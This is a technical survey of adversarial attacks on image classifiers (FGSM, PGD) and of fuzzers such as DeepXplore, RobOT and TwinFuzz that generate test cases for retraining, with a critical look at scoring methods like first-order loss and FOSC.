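# Retraining deep networks on generated adversarial test cases: scoring the cases, judging convergence, and the robustness gained

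## Adversarial examples and the cycle of testing and retraining

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer is still the same. In the best-known cases, a change too faint for a person to notice in a photograph makes an image classifier report the wrong object. Since about 2017, some software engineers have treated such inputs as failed tests. They write programs that generate thousands of failing inputs, add these to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain the network. They hope the retrained network will be more robust, meaning that it will also give correct answers for slightly changed inputs that nobody has generated yet.

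Retraining does not always make the network more robust, and it takes a lot of computation. Engineers therefore want to know in advance which failing inputs are worth training on, and most research on the cycle of testing and retraining concerns that choice.

### The loss and its gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns a probability for each possible label. Its output depends on its parameters $\theta$, often millions of numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures the network's error when the correct label is $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$,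 which lists how steeply the loss rises or falls with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same calculation works if the parameters are held fixed and the pixels are treated as the variables. The result is the input gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which has one number per pixel. A large positive number means that brightening the pixel would raise the loss quickly. Someone who wants the network to fail can use these numbers to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

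### Attacks within a budget

Testers set a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change they allow to the original input, or seed, $x_0$. Without a limit, the test would be pointless, because a picture of a cat could be changed into a picture of a dog. Under the L∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the L2 norm, $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Budgets under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image changes by 0.3, the change measures 0.3 under L∞ but 8.4 under L2.

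Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived a very cheap attack from a linear approximation. Write $g$ for the input gradient at the seed. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign:

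$$x = x_0 + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_0, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Under an L2 budget, the best linear step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\varepsilon$, so $x = x_0 + \varepsilon \, g / \|g\|_2$. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. For a toy image of three pixels with gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), for a predicted rise in loss of 0.08. The L2 step is about (0.09, −0.04, 0.02), with a predicted rise of 0.055.

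These rises look small because the toy example has only three pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear unit with $n$ weights of average size $m$. FGSM raises its activation by $\varepsilon m n$, so an image with ten times as many pixels allows ten times the effect, even though no pixel changes by a larger amount. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (on pixel values from 0 to 1) raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

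One step along a straight line can miss the worst point nearby, because the loss of a deep network curves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\right)$$

$\Pi$ stands for projection. If a step carries the image outside the budget, $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest permitted point, which under L∞ means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack. To test whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions, they ran it on each of several images from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The runs ended at many different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers.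 From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained against their own attack. At every training step they made new FGSM examples against the current parameters and trained on a half-and-half mixture of the clean loss and the loss on those examples. The deeper network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the general form of this procedure, which has the name adversarial training:

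$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_0, y)} \left[ \max_{\|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change to each seed that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters that keep this highest loss low on average over the data. In practice one runs PGD on a batch of seeds, takes one ordinary training step on the results, and repeats with the next batch. Danskin's theorem would guarantee that such a step reduces the worst-case loss if the loss were smooth and PGD found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

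Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it changes with both. Mądry and colleagues trained a network in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. It correctly classified 87.3% of unchanged test images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

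### Why retraining on failures can fail

In ordinary software, a test that reveals a bug is useful because a programmer can then fix the faulty lines, which improves the program unless the fix breaks something else. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the central work on scoring test cases by what they add to robustness, bases its argument on how neural networks differ. A network has no faulty line to fix, so the only repair is to train on the failing input, which changes parameters that every other input shares. The network may learn that input but remain wrong about its neighbours, or it may get worse elsewhere. A test case can therefore be judged only together with the retraining that follows it.

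The cleanest demonstration comes from Mądry and colleagues. When they trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks learned to classify FGSM examples and showed no robustness at all against PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that a network can learn to recognise them without becoming any harder to fool. If the test suite had consisted of FGSM examples, every test would have passed. (With small budgets the trouble largely disappears, since the loss is then nearly linear and FGSM lands close to where PGD would.)

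Retraining can also lower robustness. In *TWINFUZZ* (2026), Dai, Mo and colleagues took networks they had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples and trained them further on test cases from several generators. One of these, ADAPT, searches for inputs that raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates above a threshold. Over eleven pairings of dataset and network, further training on ADAPT's cases lowered average robust accuracy from 48.1% to 41.5% under BIM, a multi-step relative of FGSM, but raised it from 28.6% to 34.8% under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The comparison is with the networks before any further training, so some of the loss under BIM may come from the extra training itself rather than from ADAPT's cases. Separating the two would require a control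 group that had the extra training without the extra cases.

### RobOT's loop, line by line

Wang and colleagues wrote the whole cycle as a short algorithm. With robust accuracy abbreviated to RA, it runs:

```
1  f = f0
2  while RA(f, D_v, attack) < r:
3      D_t = T(f, D)
4      D = D ∪ D_t
5      retrain f on D
6  end while
7  return f
```

Line 1 starts from $f_0$, a network that has had ordinary training on the dataset $D$. Line 2 measures the network's robust accuracy on a separate validation set $D_v$ and compares it with $r$, the level the user requires. If the network falls short, line 3 calls $T$, a program that generates test cases against the current network, using the data in $D$ as seeds. $T$ can be an attack such as PGD or a fuzzer, which repeatedly mutates existing inputs and keeps the ones that look promising. Each test case keeps its seed's label, on the assumption that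 the change is too small to alter the correct answer. Line 4 adds the new cases to the training data without removing any existing data. Line 5 retrains the network; RobOT's experiments used 10 more epochs (passes over the data), or 40 for CIFAR-10. The loop then goes back to line 2, and line 7 returns the network once its robust accuracy reaches $r$.

As printed, the loop might never end, since nothing ensures that the network reaches $r$. The accompanying text adds two stopping conditions that the pseudocode lacks, a testing budget and a limit on how much accuracy on ordinary inputs the user will give up. Line 3 has a subtler problem, because $D$ contains the earlier test cases from the second round on. $T$ could use one of them as a seed and end up as far as $2\varepsilon$ from the original image, where the inherited label is less likely to be correct. An implementation should therefore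 keep track of the original seeds.

RobOT's loop resembles adversarial training but generates examples less often. Adversarial training makes new examples at every step, against the current parameters. RobOT's loop makes a large batch against one frozen network and then trains on that batch for many epochs, during which the network grows less like the one used to generate the cases. Because generation is less frequent, $T$ in line 3 can be slow or complicated. It can also generate far more cases than will be used for training, so the most useful ones can be selected.

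### The value of a test case

Choosing well requires a target. Let $D$ be the current training data, $S$ a set of candidate test cases, and $f_D$ and $f_{D \cup S}$ the networks that result from the same retraining procedure without and with $S$. The value of $S$ is

$$V(S) = \mathrm{RA}(f_{D \cup S}) - \mathrm{RA}(f_D)$$

with the same validation data and the same attack in both terms. If robust accuracy is 40% after retraining without the cases and 55% after retraining with them, they are worth 15 percentage points. The value can be zero, as with FGSM examples that teach a network nothing about PGD, and it can be negative. The second term must come from a network that has had the same extra training, which is the control missing from the comparison with ADAPT above. Every score for test cases, whether it uses the loss, neuron coverage or the network's uncertainty, is in effect a cheap guess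 at $V$.

A common way to measure what a training example $z$ contributed to a model is to retrain without $z$ and see how the loss on a test input changes. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) uses this "leave-one-out" difference as the ground truth for checking a faster approximation. The definition used here adds a case instead of removing one, and measures robust accuracy instead of loss.

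The obstacle is also the same, because each candidate needs its own retraining run, plus one shared run without any candidate. *FastIF* (2020), which speeds up the approximation, calls measurement by training another model "prohibitively expensive". *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that training VGG-16, a large image classifier of the time, took up to seven days on a single graphics processor, whereas computing a prediction and a gradient for one image took about 120 milliseconds. At those speeds, a gradient-based score for 1,000 test cases takes about two minutes, and 1,000 full training runs take up to 19 years. Retraining an existing network for ten epochs takes much less time than training from scratch, but the number of runs stays the same, and it can be large. RobOT's fuzzer produced 18,527 cases in 20 minutes for a dataset of clothing images.

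The value of a single case would be hard to measure even with unlimited computing time. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network five times with different random seeds for the data order and the starting weights. Four runs ended with a test error of 0.77% and one with 0.83%, a difference of six images in 10,000 due to chance alone. Adding one case to 60,000 training images will probably have a smaller effect than that, so one would have to average over many runs. The values of individual cases also can't simply be added together. Two nearly identical cases may each be useful alone, but the second adds almost nothing once the first is in the set. In practice, researchers therefore test a score on whole sets. They use it to select a few thousand cases, retrain once, and compare the robust accuracy with that achieved using cases selected by a competing score.

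### From DeepXplore to TwinFuzz

This line of work begins with DeepXplore (2017), in which Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage. They found errors by running several networks on the same input and looking for disagreement, and they used the majority's answer as the label. Retraining was a minor part of the paper. They added 100 generated inputs to the 60,000 training images of three small digit classifiers and trained for five more epochs. They reported accuracy 1 to 3 percentage points higher than with the same number of random or adversarial inputs, but did not measure robustness.

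RobOT (2021) made robust accuracy after retraining the goal of testing. It scores test cases by first-order loss, which adapts a criterion from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) for checking how well an attack has solved the inner maximisation in adversarial training. Xingjun Ma is an author of both papers. The journal extension, *QuoTe* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022; in print 2023), expanded the framework to cover fairness as well as robustness, and tabular data as well as images.

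In *TwinFuzz* (March 2026), Dai and colleagues kept first-order loss, added a second score that favours inputs on which the network is uncertain, and asked whether the gains carry over to attacks other than the one that supplied the seeds. Work on fuzzing for coverage has also continued. *FuzzInsight* (October 2026) compares 84 configurations of it on four image datasets and also retrains on the results, but measures the gain on held-out fuzzed inputs rather than as robust accuracy under PGD.

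## How the test cases are generated

FGSM and PGD change a seed only to raise the loss. Since DeepXplore, software engineers have built generators that also serve other purposes, such as activating unused neurons, and most return many cases per seed. Their design affects how varied the cases are and how often the seed's label is still correct for them.

### Generators that search for neuron coverage

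DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and unlabelled seeds on which they all agree. Suppose three networks classify a photograph as a car. Pei and colleagues pick one of them at random, $F_j$, and change the photograph so that $F_j$ gives "car" a lower probability while the other two still give it a high one. They also pick a hidden neuron $n$ that no earlier test has activated and try to raise its output $f_n(x)$. If $c$ is the agreed label and $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to it, the search climbs the gradient of

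$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

The main image experiments used weights of $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. As soon as $F_j$ gives a different label from the others, the search saves the image and goes on to the next seed.

DeepXplore restricts the form of the change and sets no perturbation budget. Under the lighting constraint, every pixel changes by the same amount, and the average gradient determines whether the image gets brighter or darker. A second constraint allows changes only inside one small rectangle, and a third adds several tiny black rectangles to imitate dirt on a lens.

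The search can fail if the networks are too alike. Pei and colleagues trained two copies of a small digit classifier on training sets that differed by one image, and found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average.

DLFuzz needs only one network. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, compare the network's answer on the changed image with its answer on the original. If the change is too small to matter to a person and the answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong. The search climbs

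$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i$$

where $c$ is the probability of the original label, the $c_i$ are the probabilities of the next $k$ labels, and the $n_i$ are the outputs of $m$ chosen neurons. By default $k$ is 4 and $m$ is 10, and the chosen neurons are the ones that past tests activated most often. DLFuzz also keeps a list of intermediate images. If a changed image raises coverage enough and is still close to the original, it joins the list for further mutation, so one seed can produce many cases.

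ADAPT, introduced by Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, drops the label terms and raises only the summed output of ten neurons. It finds misclassified images as a by-product. Its new contribution is the way it chooses the neurons. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as "in the last quarter of the layers" or "never activated", and a strategy gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1. A neuron's score is the sum of the weights for the features it has, and the ten highest-scoring neurons become the targets.

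ADAPT starts with 100 random strategies and records which neurons each one covers. From the latest 300 records it selects 50 strategies, favouring those that covered the most neurons as a group or individually. It creates the next 100 strategies from random pairs of these by mixing their weights and adding a little noise. On three of the four networks tested, the strategies came to favour neurons in the last quarter of the layers, but on VGG-19 they came to avoid those neurons.

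Lee and colleagues' comparison also indicates how much using gradients helps. TensorFuzz, a fuzzer that tracks coverage but does not use neuron gradients, made about 75,000 mutations per seed on the small digit classifier LeNet-4 and found no misclassified images. ADAPT found about 951 per seed with fewer than half as many mutations. Following the gradients of ten randomly chosen neurons was enough to find 192.

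### FOL-Fuzz

RobOT's own generator, FOL-Fuzz, has much the same structure as DLFuzz, but Wang and colleagues replace the neuron term with first-order loss (FOL), which is $\varepsilon$ times the length of the loss gradient. For a candidate $x'$ the objective is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{k} P(c_i) - P(c_1) + \lambda \, \mathrm{FOL}(x')$$

Here $c_1$ is the network's current label, $c_2$ to $c_k$ are the runners-up, and $P$ is the probability that the network gives to each. Wang and colleagues set $k$ to 5 and $\lambda$ to 1. If the five highest probabilities are 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, the label terms come to 0.29 − 0.70 = −0.41. If the first two change to 0.45 and 0.40, the label terms rise to 0.09, so maximizing them moves the image closer to a change of label. The last term is larger where the loss is steeper. Since FOL is the length of a gradient, following its slope means differentiating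 twice, which takes more computation than a PGD step.

The search then runs as follows:

1. Take an image $x$ from the list, which at first holds only the seed, and note its label $c_1$.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective at the current candidate, which starts as a copy of $x$.
3. Multiply the gradient by a learning rate of 0.1 and a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and add the result to the candidate. The random factor makes duplicates less likely.
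4. Check that the candidate is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and that its FOL either equals or exceeds the highest value so far or lies below a small threshold $\xi$.
5. If it passes, add it to the list. If its label also differs from $c_1$, save it as a test case.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few times, then take the next image from the list.

Step 4 has two FOL checks because Wang and colleagues want both high-FOL and low-FOL cases for retraining. But the objective only pushes FOL upwards, so a low-FOL case appears only if the search happens to land on a flat part of the loss. With $\xi$ set to $10^{-18}$, the gradient there must be practically zero. The high-FOL check therefore probably supplies most of the cases.

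The printed algorithm also lets changes add up, as RobOT's outer loop does. It measures both distance and change of label from $x$, the image just taken from the list, instead of from the original seed. If $x$ is already misclassified, a mutation that restores the correct label would count as a new failure. Comparing every candidate with the original seed and its true label solves both problems.

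### Sensei

In *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020) look for failures under changes that a camera or the weather might cause. Their tool, Sensei, can rotate an image by up to 30 degrees in either direction, shift it by up to 10% of its size, shear it slightly, zoom by up to 10%, and alter brightness and contrast. Gradient methods do poorly at finding these failures because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary. In one example, rotating a traffic sign by one degree changed the network's answer from right to wrong.

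Sensei uses a genetic search instead. Each candidate is a list of settings, for example a rotation of 12 degrees, a shift of 2 pixels and a shear of 0.05. A mutation changes one setting at random. A crossover takes the first few settings from one candidate and the rest from another, so combining (12, 2, 0.05) with (−20, −3, 0.1) could give (12, −3, 0.1). Sensei applies each new list to the original image, so changes can't pile up from one generation to the next, and then computes the network's loss on the result. The image with the highest loss replaces the original in the next round of training, and the best candidates become the parents of the next generation.

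Sensei runs its search while the network is training, with one generation per epoch, so it is closer to adversarial training than to RobOT's loop. With ten candidates per image, it tries 500 variants of each image over 50 epochs but evaluates no more than ten at a time. The network changes between epochs, so the worst variant from one epoch may not be the worst in the next, but it's usually a good place to start.

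Gao and colleagues compared Sensei's genetic search with a simpler method that draws ten random variants and trains on the worst. Training loss soon became higher with Sensei, which they took as evidence that the genetic search finds harder variants. But by then the two networks had trained on different images, which could also have affected the loss. Running both searches against the same frozen network would show which one finds harder variants.

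### TwinFuzz

TwinFuzz starts from images that an existing attack has already changed. Dai and colleagues show each one to two networks: a resistant network, which has had adversarial training and which they want to improve, and a more error-prone vulnerable one. They keep the image if both networks give the same label. A second filter compares it with the original by structural similarity (SSIM), a product of three scores for brightness, contrast and structure, and discards images that fall below a threshold. The surviving images become the seeds for fuzzing. Each has a fixed number of mutations, and every mutation moves the image by a random step along the gradient of

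$$\lambda \, \mathrm{FOL} + \beta H(\hat{Y}) + L_{CE}$$

$H(\hat{Y})$ is the entropy of the network's prediction, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, and $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Dai and colleagues derive the last two terms from information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network generalises badly if its internal representation $Z$ retains more about the input $X$ than it needs to predict the label $Y$. They look for inputs that make $\beta I(X;Z) - I(Y;Z)$ large, where $I$ is mutual information, or how much information one variable contains about another. Neither term is easy to compute, so they substitute $H(\hat{Y})$ for $I(X;Z)$ and cross-entropy for $-I(Y;Z)$, and present the sum as a lower bound.

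That doesn't follow, because the entropy is a lower bound on $I(X;Z)$ while cross-entropy is, up to a constant, an upper bound on $-I(Y;Z)$, and the sum of a lower and an upper bound is neither. The derivation also sets $H(\hat{Y}|X)$ to zero on the grounds that a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, but for a single image, the entropy of the output probabilities is exactly this conditional entropy. It is safer to treat the formula as a heuristic that rewards uncertainty and error, though it could still be useful.

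The two rewards can conflict. With two labels and $\beta = 1$, if the network gives each label 50%, the entropy and the cross-entropy are both 0.69, for a total of 1.39. If it gives the correct label only 10%, the entropy falls to 0.33 but the cross-entropy rises to 2.30, for a total of 2.63. The total therefore keeps rising as the search moves past the point of greatest uncertainty and into confident error. With two labels, the fall in the entropy term can outweigh the rise in cross-entropy only if $\beta$ is above about 3.6.

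Dai and colleagues describe TwinFuzz as label-free. The agreement filter does work without labels, but cross-entropy and first-order loss both require the correct one.

### Agreement and the decision boundary

Dai and colleagues base the agreement filter on the reasoning that an adversarial example usually fools the vulnerable network, and that if the resistant network gives the same answer, the image is probably close to the decision boundary, where a network's label changes. In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues do almost the opposite. They look for inputs on which networks disagree, and say these lie between the networks' decision boundaries.

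For example, a straight line might start at a photograph of a cat, at position 0, and lead towards images that both networks classify as a dog. The vulnerable network switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.3 and the resistant one at 0.5. The networks disagree only between 0.3 and 0.5, so every image on which they disagree is within 0.1 of a boundary. They agree at 0.1, where both are right, and at 0.51 and 0.9, where both are wrong, so an image on which they agree may be close to a boundary or far from one.

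The claim is partly true when the perturbation budget is small. If the attack can't go beyond 0.55, any image that fools both networks lies between 0.5 and 0.55, close to the resistant network's boundary. But the budget is what keeps the image close, with or without a second network. Whenever a network classifies a seed correctly and misclassifies an image within $\varepsilon$ of it, a boundary lies somewhere between the two, so the image is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary.

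Agreement adds a rough test of whether an attack that fooled the vulnerable network also fooled the resistant one. This is useful because the resistant network is the one that will be retrained. Comparing the resistant network's prediction with the correct label would be a better test. It would remove images that both networks classify correctly and keep images that they misclassify in different ways, which the agreement filter discards. The labels are already available because the objective uses them.

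Dai and colleagues tested the filter by removing it, and retraining then worked less well. This supports the filter, but it would also happen if the filter helped only by finding images that fool the resistant network. DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary, so running it from both the retained and the discarded images would show which group is closer to a boundary.

### When the seed's label no longer holds

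If changing a seed also changes the correct answer, the label inherited from the seed is wrong, and retraining on the case teaches the network a mistake.

The simplest safeguard is a limit on distance. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 images that DLFuzz had generated and found none whose correct label had changed. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because they were judging their own tool and the images came from at most 120 seeds, so many of them must have been similar. They give the distance limit as 0.02, yet the average distance on two of the digit classifiers was 0.27 to 0.28, so the limit probably applies only to images that are kept for further mutation. DeepXplore's changes to the digits were plainly visible, with an average distance of 8.26 by the same measure.

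Pixel distance is also an imperfect measure of how much an image's meaning has changed, which is why TwinFuzz uses structural similarity. *CAGFuzz* (2019) instead uses cosine similarity to compare the two images' deep features, the values that a neural network computes from them internally. This can catch changes that a pixel count would miss, but small changes can mislead that network too.

For natural changes, the safe range depends on the task. Gao and colleagues left their face classifiers out of the test with all six kinds of change because faces are very sensitive to colour changes. Rotating a picture of a shirt by 30 degrees is harmless, but rotating some traffic signs can change their meaning because it changes the direction of an arrow.

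Some kinds of data permit a stronger guarantee that a generated test case keeps its original label. When Pei and colleagues tested detectors of malicious Android apps, they let DeepXplore add entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, but not delete any or change the code. A malicious app therefore stays malicious however many entries the search adds, but no comparable rule exists for photographs.

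The label can also be wrong from the start. DLFuzz treats the network's prediction on the seed as the correct label, so if that prediction is wrong, a change that corrects it counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues avoided this by starting only from images that the networks classified correctly.

### Near-copies from one seed

Pei and colleagues warned in 2017 that the number of failing inputs is a poor measure of a test suite, since tiny changes to one failing image produce many more with the same cause. Lee and colleagues, who counted distinct pairs of a seed and a wrong label as well as cases, found an extreme example on LeNet-4. They ran DLFuzz on 20 seeds with its default rule for choosing neurons, and it produced about 21,600 cases, all from a single seed and with the same wrong label. The default rule picks the neurons activated most often, and these hardly change during the search,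 so DLFuzz keeps pushing the image in much the same direction.

ADAPT does better but has a milder form of the same problem. On LeNet-5, a slightly larger digit classifier, it found failures from all 20 seeds and 109 distinct pairs, but it produced about 79,500 cases, or roughly 730 per pair. Wang and colleagues noticed this when they ran ADAPT and FOL-Fuzz for 20 minutes each on four datasets. ADAPT generated more cases on average, 17,864 against 13,667, but tended to generate many of them around one seed.

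The neuron term in DeepXplore's objective is meant to make the test cases more diverse. Pei and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 digits with and without the term, three times each. In the first run, the term raised their measure of diversity from 237.9 to 283.3 and lowered the number of failures from 871 to 776. Both numbers moved in the same directions in the other two runs. But they measured diversity as the average distance between each generated image and its own seed, so the experiment shows that the term leads to larger changes to the seeds, not that the generated images differ more from one another.

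A simple remedy is to spend less effort on each seed. DeepXplore moves on after one failure, and TwinFuzz moves on when a seed has used up its mutations. Neither rule helps with seeds that never produce a failure. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023) built Aster, which generates replacement seeds. It reduced the number of unsuccessful seeds by 31% on average for loss-based fuzzers and 22% for coverage-based ones. The fuzzers also generated 166% and 110% more cases, respectively, but it's hard to tell how many were near-copies without a count of distinct failures.

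## Scoring a test case by its loss and gradient

A fuzzer can return hundreds of failing cases for one seed. Ranking them by the network's loss on each case, or by the gradient of that loss, takes the least computation.

### Zero-order loss

In RobOT, Jingyi Wang and colleagues start with the loss itself, under the name zero-order loss:

$$\mathrm{ZOL}(x) = L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the test case and $y$ is the correct label of its seed. The idea comes from the inner maximisation in adversarial training. If three changed versions of the same handwritten 7 have losses of 0.4, 1.9 and 2.6, the third is closest to the maximum, so it is the one to train on.

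Loss can be misleading when comparing cases from different seeds. Suppose the highest loss within the budget is 4.0 for a smudged 7 and 1.2 for a clearly written 1. A weak attack on the 7 that reaches only 2.0 then ranks above an attack on the 1 that reaches the full 1.2. If an engineer selects by loss alone, the retraining set may fill up with weak attacks on seeds that are already hard for the network. Jingyi Wang and colleagues reject zero-order loss for this reason.

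Their objection is sound if the aim is to imitate adversarial training, which needs the worst case for every seed. Selecting by loss might still work well, since the hard seeds may also be the ones where the network has the most to learn. RobOT's experiments don't test selection by plain loss, because they use the gradient-based score throughout.

An engineer could also divide the loss by the highest loss that a strong attack reaches from the same seed. The 7 would then score 50% and the 1 would score 100%. But this requires a separate attack on every seed, with a new gradient at each step. The alternative is to use a single gradient to estimate how far the case is from its maximum.

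### FOSC in the L∞ norm

Yisen Wang and colleagues introduced such an estimate, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), in their 2019 paper on the convergence of adversarial training. (Yisen Wang and Jingyi Wang, RobOT's first author, are different people.)

Let $x_0$ be the seed, $x$ the test case and $g$ the gradient of the loss at the test case, not at the seed. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all images within $\varepsilon$ of the seed. If the loss were a straight slope, moving from $x$ to another image $x'$ would raise it by the inner product $\langle x' - x, g \rangle$, which multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient and adds up the results. FOSC is the largest such rise within the budget:

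$$c(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \langle x' - x, g \rangle$$

To solve this, split the move into two parts, one measured from the seed to $x'$ and one from the seed to $x$:

$$\langle x' - x, g \rangle = \langle x' - x_0, g \rangle - \langle x - x_0, g \rangle$$

The second part is fixed, since the test case already exists. Under the L∞ norm, every pixel of $x'$ may differ from the seed by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The first part is therefore largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in FGSM. Pixel $i$ then adds $\varepsilon |g_i|$, and the total is $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. So

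$$c(x) = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x - x_0, g \rangle$$

The first term is the predicted gain from starting at the seed and using the whole budget. The second is the part of that gain the current change has already achieved.

For a three-pixel image with a budget of 0.1, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) at the test case, and a change so far of (0.1, −0.1, −0.05), the first term is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the second is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.065. FOSC is therefore 0.015, all of it from the third pixel, which has moved in the wrong direction. In general, no pixel can contribute less than zero, so FOSC can't be negative. A pixel contributes zero if it has moved the full distance in the right direction, $\varepsilon |g_i|$ if it hasn't moved, and $2\varepsilon |g_i|$ if it has moved the full distance in the wrong direction.

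The length of the gradient alone could not replace FOSC. Without a budget, the gradient is zero where the loss peaks. Within a budget, the highest permitted loss usually lies on the boundary, where the gradient is not zero but points out of the permitted region, so no permitted step can follow it. Yisen Wang and colleagues therefore based FOSC on the Frank-Wolfe gap, a measure from constrained optimisation that accounts for the boundary. If the loss were concave (curved like a dome), FOSC would be an upper limit on how much it could still rise within the budget, because a concave function never rises above its tangent. The loss of a deep network is not generally concave, so FOSC is only an estimate.

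FOSC is zero when every pixel either has moved by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign or has a zero gradient. If every pixel has moved by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction and none has a zero gradient, the test case is a local maximum, because any small permitted move lowers the loss. A gradient of zero for all pixels is much weaker evidence, because the test case may be at a maximum, at a minimum or on a plateau. Jingyi Wang and colleagues say in *RobOT* that the loss has reached its highest value when FOSC is zero. That is too strong in both cases, since even a local maximum may be lower than another maximum elsewhere in the budget.

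The code for the 2019 method, *pgd_attack.py*, computes the L∞ formula after every PGD step and reuses the gradient for the next step, so the score adds very little work. Two details could mislead someone who copies the code. First, it measures the change from the attack's starting point, which is the seed only when the random start is off (the default). With a random start, a pixel could begin at the lower limit and end at the upper one, and its contribution would be $-\varepsilon |g_i|$ instead of zero. Second, the code keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 but leaves this limit out of the score. A pure white pixel cannot get brighter, yet if its gradient is positive, the formula still counts $\varepsilon |g_i|$ as an available gain. On handwritten digits, where most pixels are pure black, this could inflate the score considerably.

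### Does a low FOSC go with a strong attack?

Yisen Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained an eight-layer network with ten-step PGD, using a perturbation budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. They then ran the same attack on the test images, sorted the results by FOSC into 20 groups between 0.0 and 0.1, and computed the network's accuracy and average loss for each group. As FOSC fell, accuracy fell and average loss rose, both roughly linearly.

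They also followed 20 randomly chosen images through each step of the attack. FOSC fell consistently towards zero, while the loss rose and levelled off at widely different values. This is the best evidence for RobOT's objection to zero-order loss, since a loss that is the maximum for one image can occur early in the attack on another.

The experiment supports FOSC as a measure of attack strength, but only for one adversarially trained network and images that had gone through a full ten-step attack. It did not retrain on each group separately, so it didn't measure how useful a test case is for retraining. It also used the exact L∞ formula, so its results may not hold for the simpler formula that RobOT derives for the L2 norm.

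### RobOT's L2 formula and the missing term

Jingyi Wang and colleagues wanted a version for L2 because many testing tools limit the Euclidean length of the change. They give it as

$$\mathrm{FOL}(x) = \varepsilon \|g\|_2$$

where $\|g\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. RobOT prints the L∞ formula just above it, with the term $\langle x - x_0, g \rangle$. In the L2 formula the term is gone, although only the norm was supposed to change.

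The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that an inner product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths. Jingyi Wang and colleagues apply it to the whole move from $x$ to $x'$ and get

$$|\langle x' - x, g \rangle| \le \|x' - x\|_2 \, \|g\|_2 \le \varepsilon \|g\|_2$$

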